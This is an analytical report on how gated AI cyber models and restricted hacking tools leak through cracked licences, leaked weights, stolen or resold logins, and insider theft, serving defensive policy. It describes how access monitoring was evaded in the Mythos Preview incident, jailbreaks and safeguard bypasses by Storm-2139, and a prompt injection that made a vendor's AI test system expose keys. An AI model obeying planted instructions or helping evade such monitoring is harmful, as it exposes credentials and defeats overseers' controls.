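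The Shellter Project released Elite 11.0, a more capable edition, on April 16, 2025. By the end of that month criminals were using it to hide Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. In mid-May someone offered Elite 11.0 for sale on a forum. Other groups used it to spread two more programs of this kind, one through fake sponsorship offers to YouTubers and the other through links under videos about cheating in games.

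All of this may have come from one customer. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* examined five malicious files from these campaigns and found that all had the same licence expiry time, to the millisecond, on April 17, 2026. If the Shellter Project generates that time separately for each licence, as Elastic thinks possible, criminals had acquired a single copy. If the licence was for one year, the customer bought it the day after release and criminals had it within about ten days.

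The Shellter Project confirmed that a company that had recently bought licences had "leaked their copy of the software". SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reports this but also describes the copy as stolen from the customer, so it is unclear whether the company was careless, dishonest or robbed. The Shellter Project said it could identify the customer only after Elastic published its findings and supplied samples.

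The Shellter Project then called Elastic reckless for staying silent for several months, and said that only luck had kept the customer from receiving a new version that was better at evading detection. Elastic says it made the discovery in mid-June, a few weeks before it published. Whichever account is right, Shellter could not see for itself who was using its product and depended on another company to tell it.

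Shellter puts an expiry time in every file it produces, and the main functions stop working once that time passes. The other tools lacked this safeguard, or criminals had already removed it. If the criminals left Shellter's check in place, their copy would work for a year. Elastic still expected the copy to keep circulating among criminals and perhaps reach state-aligned groups. It also thought more capable attackers would study the copy and build its features into their own tools.

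### What the customer of a hosted model holds

Each of these leaks involved a file that worked wherever it was run. An approved user of Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber has only an account, which is checked on the provider's servers. The customer therefore has nothing to crack, and the head-start forecast is right about this leak route.

The makers of restricted tools have begun to use the same remedy where they can. MDSec, which Nayak accused, sells a tool called Nighthawk. After looking closely at how competitors lost their tools, it concluded that trial copies installed at the customer's site are among the most likely ways for a product to leak, and it refuses to supply them. A serious buyer who insists on trying Nighthawk gets access to an isolated laboratory that MDSec hosts, and must agree not to extract anything from it.

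Once the buyer has paid, though, MDSec hands over the program, with about as much protection as a vendor can add. It sells only in countries covered by its existing export licences, to organisations that take at least three seats, and it asks who ultimately owns the company. Every build is unique and contains several watermarks that identify the buyer. MDSec still concedes in *Nighthawk* that "any licensing system can be cracked". Network testers often have to work where they can't reach an outside server or where the client won't let its data pass through one, so a hosted version of the full product would be much harder to sell.

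A hosted model's customer can still pass on its login, and the loan, resale and theft of logins raise separate problems. A fake company of the kind Kremez described could also apply for a login, but the provider could close its account, whereas Nayak's impostors got a program.

An exploit the model writes can also leak, but it is less valuable than a copy of Cobalt Strike, which is useful inside almost any network. The exploit works against one flaw until people patch it, and whoever receives it can't ask the model for another.

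Finally, many customers write their own software around the model to feed it code, run its commands and test the results. This software can leak in full, and an outsider could connect it to another model, perhaps one with public weights. Eriksen remarked that smaller models may match Mythos when skilled people use them with better tools, which suggests that the leaked software would be useful to an attacker. However, nobody seems to have measured how much of the gated models' performance comes from the surrounding software.

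Detection should also be easier than it was for Shellter, because a provider can compare behaviour across accounts. The exception is customers whose requests Anthropic does not keep.

### When the customer does get the weights

Once a developer hands over a model's weights, approved customers can pass on a working copy, as they could with earlier hacking tools. Two companies found this out early. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and whom it approved case by case, for non-commercial research only. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent, which let anybody download the models from other people's computers.

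LLaMA had no licence check to remove. Meta controlled access only through an application form, and once a copy leaked, Meta could ask websites to take down links but could not disable the copies people had downloaded. Within days, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended the process. That July, it released the next generation, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download.

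The second case resembles Nayak's story about Brute Ratel. In late January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral, a French developer that kept its best model behind a paid service. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the link and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. A watermark can help a company identify whose copy leaked, but it can't help recover the copy.

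Neither leaked model had been restricted for its hacking ability, and neither was the strongest of its day. The leaks are relevant because Meta and Mistral restricted access in the usual way, by giving the file only to people they had chosen to trust. One file leaked within a week, and the other leaked through a single employee. A developer that shared a cyber model's weights with 200 vetted organisations would be relying on every one of their employees not to leak them, and Nayak was in the same position with his 350 customers.

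No tier of Anthropic's or OpenAI's gated programmes lets customers install the company's strongest models on their own hardware, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will leave only records there. The closest equivalents to Brute Ratel's customers are the cloud partners, which are outside companies whose machines hold the whole product. There are only a few of them, and they are among the best-defended companies in the world.

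Outside the gated cyber programmes, some models can run on customers' own hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons design laboratory in New Mexico. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models for installation in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. Less is publicly known about which models run on classified government networks.

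Unlike the LLaMA release, an installation like Google's need not give the customer a readable file. The developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, and only while the model runs. This is stronger than a licence check. Whoever cracked Cobalt Strike had the complete program and only needed to remove the check, whereas a customer with encrypted weights has no usable copy to pass on until they defeat the hardware. But unlike a user of a hosted model, the customer has the machine in their own building and as much time as they like to attack it.

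Pressure for such installations will probably come from the customers that the gated programmes are most meant to help. Operators of power grids and flight systems, for example, often keep these systems off the internet on purpose. A developer that shipped a gated model to these sites would get useful work done there, but the model could then leak in a way that is not possible through other customers' accounts.

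Few criminals own the chips to run stolen weights, but one who does could host the model and rent access to the others. Sellers on criminal markets already rent out Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel this way. In 2023, Sophos found Brute Ratel offered for $2,250 a year plus a $500 set-up fee.

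## Whether access can be borrowed, resold or stolen

A login to a restricted program can be resold or stolen even if nobody can copy the program. Restricted physical tools have also been resold, including the phone-unlocking devices that the Israeli company Cellebrite sells mainly to police and other government agencies. The devices get past the lock on supported phones and copy messages, photos and other data. In February 2019, Forbes reported that used units were selling on eBay for as little as $100, when a new one cost about $6,000. Matthew Hickey, a security researcher, bought a dozen and found records of which phones the previous owners had searched, and when. Cellebrite had written to customers asking them to return old units instead of selling them.

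Any check Cellebrite made covered only a unit's first buyer, and the company had no part in the resale. A second-hand unit has only the unlocking methods from its last update and fails on many newer phones. An AI provider can close an account that has changed hands, but until it does, a borrowed login gives access to the same model the approved customer uses. The login may also give access to the customer's earlier work, which for a security team can include flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

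### The Mythos Preview incident

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who also showed its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

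To reach Anthropic's most restricted model, the group needed a login and the model's web address. It reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Members then guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which they knew from data stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. The thieves had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool that somebody else had already compromised, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

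Anthropic has confirmed only part of this. In April it said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The live demonstration leaves little doubt that the outsiders were using the model. Several other claims come only from Bloomberg's source, including that the group had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models and had avoided cybersecurity work. The technology site VKTR noted at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

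Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut the group off. Bloomberg published its story exactly two weeks after April 7, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it probably learned of the intrusion from journalists rather than from its own logs.

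The group's behaviour may explain why. Its members reportedly asked only for simple things such as websites, to avoid drawing Anthropic's attention. Monitoring for dangerous requests will miss an intruder who makes none. That failure is tolerable with hobbyists but would matter much more if the intruder wanted exploits. The Next Web noted that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning, so someone with worse intentions would not have needed two weeks to get them.

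In *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), John Gruber of the blog Daring Fireball argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, the company had failed badly and people should assume, as Lindner did of China, that hostile intelligence agencies had access too. If the breach was no big deal, he argued, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a dangerous model can be used harmlessly for a fortnight, depending on what its users ask for. It is reasonable to suspect that intelligence agencies could have gained access, but a hobby group's success is not evidence that they did.

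Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the gate had failed "at its weakest link" before the model's abilities became an issue. He called access controls "a policy, not an architecture". The reported details support him. If a contractor's login opened Mythos to anyone who could guess where to send a request, then the model was protected partly because few people knew its address.

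The incident also changes the estimate behind the leak forecast. David Lindner had estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use Mythos, but the reported leak came through a firm that tests models for Anthropic, and a count of customers would miss its staff. The group gained the use of an account. Nobody has reported that it obtained weights, and if O'Brien is right, Anthropic ended the leak by closing the access.

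### The report of Chinese access

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had got in and how the White House had found out.

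The public record adds almost nothing to that. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's reasons in a post on X and mentioned only a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that a trusted partner had found in Fable 5. O'Brien noted that the White House had not confirmed Semafor's story. In August, a group of Democratic senators complained about the process in a letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which says the order cited "an undisclosed national security concern".

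Accounts of the suspicion also differ. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited Semafor as reporting that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had discovered. Semafor's article, as updated on June 13, does not connect the group to the jailbreak. The difference matters because Fable was on public sale, so anyone with an ordinary account could have tried to jailbreak it, while reaching Mythos would have required an approved user's access. The only established fact is that one source told a reporter that officials had a suspicion, which does not confirm that China already has the gated models.

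The order showed that a provider can know a great deal about an account without knowing who is using it. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationalities in real time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored access gradually after negotiations.

### The trade in accounts

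Access to public AI models is sold on an established black market. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), based on several months of research by Kirk and his colleagues at Okta, which sells login and identity software, reports that resellers offer access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Some open accounts in bulk under false identities and use up the free credits that cloud providers and AI companies give new customers. One such service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users, which Okta learned because the operators had misconfigured their system.

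Other resellers steal accounts from paying customers. In April, a software architect found a $25,000 charge for AI use he had not authorised, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. The thieves often don't need a password, because the service gives the browser a session token after a user logs in, and anyone who copies that token can use the account without logging in. Malware called an infostealer collects these tokens and any API keys from infected computers.

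Okta examined a batch of such data, released on Telegram on August 2, from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It found thousands of session tokens that still worked, for both technology companies and AI providers, and dozens of working API keys. The number of machines is therefore not a count of stolen AI accounts, and it covers only this batch, not the whole market.

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against a group of resellers it later named Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, they gathered API keys its customers had left exposed, used them to reach AI models hosted by Microsoft, got around some of the safeguards, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft seized a website the group depended on, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.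 The accounts belonged to genuine customers, so checking who was opening an account would not have stopped the group.

Hackers also use stolen accounts for their own attacks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, stolen accounts give hackers something to sell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the account's owner. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one company's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, switching between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic, and got inside at least 14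 of 42 targets. In both cases, Anthropic traced the keys to customers' systems, not its own.

Providers can find it hard to tell when an account is shared. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Buyers also can't be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. An advertisement for Mythos on a criminal forum would therefore be poor evidence that the seller had it.

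This retail trade would probably not work well with gated models. It depends on plentiful, interchangeable accounts, so that a reseller who loses one can move customers to the next. The service that Okta describes in most detail sold Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, both public models. Gated accounts are few, each belongs to a named organisation or person, and Anthropic caps the number of users per organisation in its higher tiers. A reseller who shared one with hundreds of strangers would probably lose it quickly. An intruder who steals a single gated login and keeps it secret is a greater danger.

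### Whether identity checks will fail

Hudson Rock, a company that sells information about infostealer infections, thinks checking users' identities won't keep criminals out. It published InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* after the June order, when it expected AI companies to adopt the kind of identity checks that banks use. It argued that criminals routinely get around these checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which have relied on them for years. They buy accounts that somebody else has already verified, present stolen passports, or use AI-generated faces and voices to pass a live check. They can also steal the session of a user who has already passed. Hudson Rock counted more than 30,000 corporate logins related to OpenAI in infostealer data. It added that hackers will want the passports and face scans that any company collects, and that stolen ones would supply material for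 more forged identities.

Okta and Hudson Rock both have a commercial interest in making this threat look large. Anthropic would prefer its checks to work, yet its report supports part of their case. The report describes a criminal group that sent victims through another service's genuine identity check and captured the verified sessions. The group had also automated the steps for opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and stockpiled the accounts.

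Hudson Rock also wrote that criminals already treat access to restricted models as a standard commodity, but its examples are verified accounts for people avoiding geographic or identity restrictions, not logins to gated programmes. Its argument is strongest for gated programmes that accept individual applicants, such as Anthropic's Defense Access, because it expects forgers to pass the photo ID and live selfie checks. A forger would gain less from OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which no longer loosens the safeguards on the newest general models.

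Organisations face stricter checks, and a front company like those that reportedly bought Brute Ratel would also have to invent a professional history. But a thief who infects a tester's laptop can use the tester's approved access without a fake history, so once a firm has been admitted, protecting logins probably matters more than vetting.

### What hardware keys and monitoring can stop

A hardware key protects the login itself with a secret that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the service sends a fresh challenge, the key signs it, and the signature works only for that service's real web address. A fake login page gets nothing its operator can reuse, and a user who wants to lend a login has to hand over the key. Passkeys do the same with a secret that can also be stored on a phone or computer. Okta recommends them partly because they make fake sign-ups more expensive. In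 one month it recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register at one AI video company, from only 251 network addresses. It had not yet seen a passkey in any sign-up fraud it tracks.

Neither device protects the session after login. If malware copies the session token once an approved user has logged in, the intruder doesn't need the key. A provider can shorten sessions, or accept requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed, as OpenAI does for API use of GPT-6 Cyber. An address list blocks a thief who connects from elsewhere, but it is less effective against one who sends requests through the customer's own infected machine, because those come from an approved address.

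Turning off API keys may do more, because the Storm-2139 defendants, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist all relied on keys that worked for whoever had them. People tend to leave such keys in code and configuration files and forget about them. Anthropic's programme is already phasing them out, so customers who run automated work must find another way to connect it.

Once an intruder is inside an account, only monitoring can find them. A provider can look for a new device, unusual hours, or a sudden change in the kind of work. A run of requests for exploits is a warning sign in an ordinary account, but intruders are hardest to spot in accounts with Red Team Access, which have the loosest safeguards. Those accounts exist to develop exploits, so the same requests look normal, and the provider has to work out whether the target belongs to a client who agreed to the test.

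Privacy arrangements make stolen access harder to investigate. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring could still flag a stolen account while it is in use. But finding out later what the thief had asked would depend on the customer's own records, and the thief may have got the login from that customer's systems.

### What Anthropic has found so far

Anthropic's September report contains the best public evidence that the gate has held. The attackers in its cases used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either. Criminals were stealing Claude keys throughout this period, but apparently none of those keys gave them access to Mythos.

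Anthropic does not identify the exception, but only one case in the report fits. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, wanted training data on cybersecurity before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, and first tried to get it from Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees thought weaker. Because Fable is a public model and its filters defeated the attempt, the case doesn't show whether vetting works. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and noted that the general public can't reach them.

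There are reasons not to read too much into this. When the period ended, Mythos Preview had existed for less than five months and Fable for less than three, and Fable was switched off for part of that time. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a full count. Attackers also needed Mythos less than one might expect. Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to automate a search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month without any gated model. Finally, the Discord group was using Mythos Preview in April, inside the period, but doesn't appear in the report. Its use was reportedly harmless, so it may have fallen outside the scope, but a state service that took equal care to look ordinary might not have appeared either.

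At least one attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group, has tried to get a Claude model before its release. The attackers had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies before they turned to the AI industry. They planted instructions in material that one AI vendor's automated test system would read, and the system exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. They used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Their stated goal was the pre-release model, but they tried more than a dozen routes to it and all failed. Anthropic also warned that groups were trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The Discord group had reportedly succeeded through an evaluator a few months into the same period.

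### How partners lengthen the chain

Each organisation that joins a gated programme brings its own employees, contractors and software. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries to its programme, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members. This denies attackers a list of targets, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the new members protect their accounts.

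Members of OpenAI's partner programme use its cyber models on behalf of their own customers. They include consulting firms such as Accenture, PwC and KPMG, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI states that access does not pass from the approved partner to its customers, so only the partner's staff add to the number of people with a login. OpenAI depends on the partner to know which staff should have one and to remove those who leave. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include identity verification, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

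When a partner builds a model into a product, the product needs its own credential to send requests, and no person with a hardware key is present for each request. The product may also give the model material written by strangers, such as a suspicious email or a client's code. The vendor's test system that leaked its keys was similarly vulnerable because it processed hostile instructions while holding valuable credentials. A partner can reduce the risk by keeping the credential where the model can't reach it and by limiting the requests the product can make.

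Anthropic uses outside evaluators to test its models, and shortening the chain by removing them would make the public rely more on Anthropic's own judgment of how dangerous a model is. After the April incident, Lindner argued that companies need to limit who has access to their most vital systems. For an evaluator, that could mean a login that opens only one named model, from one place, for the length of one test. In April a guessed web address reportedly worked, which suggests that at least one evaluator's login could open more than that.

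## Whether insiders at the maker will take it out

The maker's own staff can often reach the whole tool, and vetting customers and protecting their logins does not stop staff from taking it. Employees or contractors have taken restricted material out of the CIA, the NSA, the spyware vendor NSO Group and Trenchant, which sells exploits to the US government and its allies and is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. In a comparable case at an AI company, Linwei Ding took technical documents from Google.

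| Insider | Apparent motive | What left | How the maker found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant | Money | Eight exploit components, 2022–2025 | The FBI told it that a foreign broker had its code | 87 months in prison |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA developer | Revenge | At least 180 gigabytes, in April 2016 | WikiLeaks announced that it had the files | 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes |
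| A programmer at NSO Group | Money, when facing dismissal | Code for NSO's spyware | The intended buyer told NSO | Indicted in Israel in 2018 |
| Harold Martin, NSA contractor | Apparently hoarding | About 50 terabytes over two decades | Reportedly a tip from the security company Kaspersky | Nine years |
| Nghia Pho, NSA developer | Working from home | Classified files, 2010–2015 | Not officially explained | 66 months |
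| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | His own start-up | More than 2,000 pages, 2022–2023 | It noticed later uploads and searched its logs | Convicted in January 2026 |

### Money, grievance and convenience

Williams stole for money although he was already well paid. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, anxiety and burnout, and his brother wrote that he was under financial pressure. Prosecutors blamed a growing taste for luxury. In April 2022 he used a false name to contact a Russian company that buys exploits and resells them, including to the Russian government. Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the most. They did not name the company in court, but CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to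 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reported that details read out at his plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero.

Williams signed a separate contract for each of the eight components. The first was worth about $240,000 and another $2 million. He was to receive more than $4 million in total, and had received about $1.3 million when the FBI caught him. The buyer also paid for updates to keep the exploits working. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes one deal that included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

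Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, a figure that came from Williams's own estimate of what just two of the tools were worth.

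Schulte, who wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence until 2016, leaked the centre's files over a grievance. After a dispute with another developer, the CIA moved him to a different branch and removed him from a project. He restored his own administrator rights to the project. His managers noticed, warned him and revoked the developers' administrator rights, but he had secretly kept one administrator session open. On April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to copy the centre's archives and then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the files to WikiLeaks, which published them from March 2017 as Vault 7. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the leak as revenge for the agency's response to his security breaches. His 40-year sentence also covers child sexual abuse material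 that the FBI found on his computer.

Resentment and money may both have been motives at NSO Group. According to Israeli prosecutors, a senior programmer copied the company's code in 2018 after NSO had called him to a hearing about his dismissal. They said he had searched online for ways around the company's protection against copying, then posed as a hacker who had broken into NSO and asked for $50 million in cryptocurrency. The intended buyer reported him to the company, and the police arrested him before he could complete a sale.

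Martin and Pho seem to have wanted neither money nor revenge. Martin, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, filled his home and car with government data, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. Prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it to anyone. Pho developed hacking tools for the NSA and said he took files home to do extra work, hoping for a better performance review. In 2017 newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained NSA material from his home computer through antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Kaspersky said its software had uploaded an archive of NSA tools from an American's computer, but that it had deleted the archive and shared it with nobody. Even if Kaspersky's account is right, the tools reached a foreign company because an employee took work home.

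Background checks did not prevent any of this. Schulte, Martin and Pho all held security clearances, which require a much deeper investigation than a private employer can do, and Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Such checks are better at finding past problems than at predicting a dispute with a colleague four years after hiring.

The threat of prison may also be weaker for commercial secrets than for state ones. Prosecutors charged Williams with theft of trade secrets, not espionage. His lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products and that nobody could show he knew they would reach the Russian government. An AI model's weights are also commercial property, so an employee who sold them would probably face charges closer to Williams's than to Schulte's.

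### How long the thefts went unnoticed

Trenchant stored its code on a network with no internet connection, which kept outsiders away, but Williams copied files to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then removed anything that identified him or his employer. He also had "super user" access to the network, so he could see all the activity on it and the logs that might have recorded his own.

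When the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, Williams had been selling for two and a half years. He became general manager that month and oversaw the company's inquiry into the leak. The investigator found that nobody had broken into the secure network, and Trenchant later fired a developer. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

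In June 2025 Williams sold another tool for $500,000 and delivered it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the case. When they asked how a thief might have got code out without setting off an alarm, he described an insider with a phone or an external drive. In August he admitted that he had taken code that way.

The CIA's review of the Schulte case explains in more detail how an insider could go unnoticed. A task force finished it in October 2017, and prosecutors later used part of it as evidence. The Justice Department then gave a redacted excerpt to Senator Ron Wyden, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Wyden (2020) attached the excerpt to a letter asking the Director of National Intelligence what he was doing about such failures.

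The task force found that developers shared administrator passwords and that the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. Users could access old data indefinitely, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so someone who needed one could reach many. The agency did not monitor what users did on the network or keep a thorough record of server activity, so it learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. If a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

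The missing records also left the CIA unsure what Schulte had taken, with estimates ranging from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of all the tools, because the folder was better protected, WikiLeaks had published older versions when newer ones would have been easier to use, and the folder's size of several terabytes "made it harder to export". Prosecutors later said that Schulte had copied the entire development archives, which is hard to reconcile with the task force's view unless he withheld some of them from WikiLeaks.

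Most of these failures were routine. The network met all of the CIA's security requirements at the time, but the task force wrote that the agency had been too slow to add protections it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government. The centre's staff were under pressure to build tools and put that ahead of protecting them. They also had no plans for limiting the damage if the tools got out.

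Trenchant, the CIA and NSO all learned of their losses from outsiders. Trenchant found out when a broker tried to sell its code, the CIA when WikiLeaks published its material, and NSO when the intended buyer reported the offer. A buyer who wanted to use the material secretly would not have alerted them.

### Where the Coruna iPhone kit came from

Trenchant's name has also come up in connection with Coruna, a kit that can infect an iPhone when its owner merely visits a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published in March, describes 23 exploits arranged in five complete sequences. The exploits target iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023 and do not work on the latest version.

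Google's researchers tracked three users of the kit during 2025. In February they captured parts of it that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites and was stealing cryptocurrency from visitors with vulnerable phones. The criminals had left a development version on one of the sites, which exposed the exploits' internal names and the name Coruna.

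Google's researchers could not tell how the kit had passed between these groups. They thought its movement suggested an active market in "second hand" zero-days. They also noted that the developers had documented the exploits in native English.

The phone-security company iVerify went further in identifying the maker. Its co-founder Rocky Cole told Wired that Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other code publicly attributed to the US government, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says without qualification that the United States built the kit, and that somebody later leaked or stole it and resold it.

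In 2023 Kaspersky revealed Operation Triangulation, a spying operation it had discovered on iPhones connected to its own office network. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026), one of the kit's five exploits for the iPhone's kernel, the core of its operating system, is an updated version of one used in that operation. All five are built on shared code, and Kaspersky was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both the kit and the earlier operation, but it did not say who.

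Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment, according to *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026).

Only part of the path from Trenchant to the criminals has been proved. Williams admitted in court that he stole eight components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, it said the company had sold tools stolen from an American firm to at least one unauthorised user, The Stack reported. No court has tested this government finding. The claim that Trenchant wrote Coruna rests on the two anonymous former employees.

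No public evidence shows that Williams sold Coruna or any part of it. Prosecutors referred to the stolen components only as Items 1 to 8 and never said which devices or programs the components attacked. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* also notes that how the kit got out remains unclear. The dates are compatible with a sale by Williams, since he was selling to a Russian broker from 2022 and a suspected Russian group had Coruna by the summer of 2025. But the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, which is harder to explain if Williams sold the kit directly to Russia. The kit may have left its maker by some other route, or more than once.

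Criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that sends people to pages carrying kits from the Coruna family and another iPhone kit, DarkSword. The advertisements targeted over 47 countries. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) described another group that bought web traffic and used both kits against the visitors.

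### What an AI company's employee could carry

Ding's case is the best evidence that the same motives exist at AI companies, although he did not take a model. Between 2022 and 2023, while he was a software engineer at Google and was founding an AI company in China, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. The pages covered the design of Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

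Google had records of Ding's copying but did not act on them for well over a year. In December 2023 it noticed new uploads and questioned Ding, who said he was not planning to leave but resigned later that month. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, Google searched his past activity and found the earlier copying. The logs helped to convict him, and prosecutors could not have gotten such evidence as easily from the CIA's network. But by then the documents had been outside the company for a long time.

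His lawyer told the jury that thousands of Google employees could open the same documents, and argued that Google had chosen openness over security. This did not persuade the jury that the documents were public property. But the lawyer's account of how a technology company works is believable, and it suggests that technical documents at AI companies are often available to many more people than the weights are.

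Some of those documents would help an outsider build a cyber model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training its general model further, so an employee could copy the training examples and instructions for that extra step without taking the model. These would probably fit on a memory stick. A criminal with no model would have little use for them, but a rival company, or anyone able to retrain a strong open-weight model, could train its own model with them and gain part of what OpenAI learned about making a model better at hacking.

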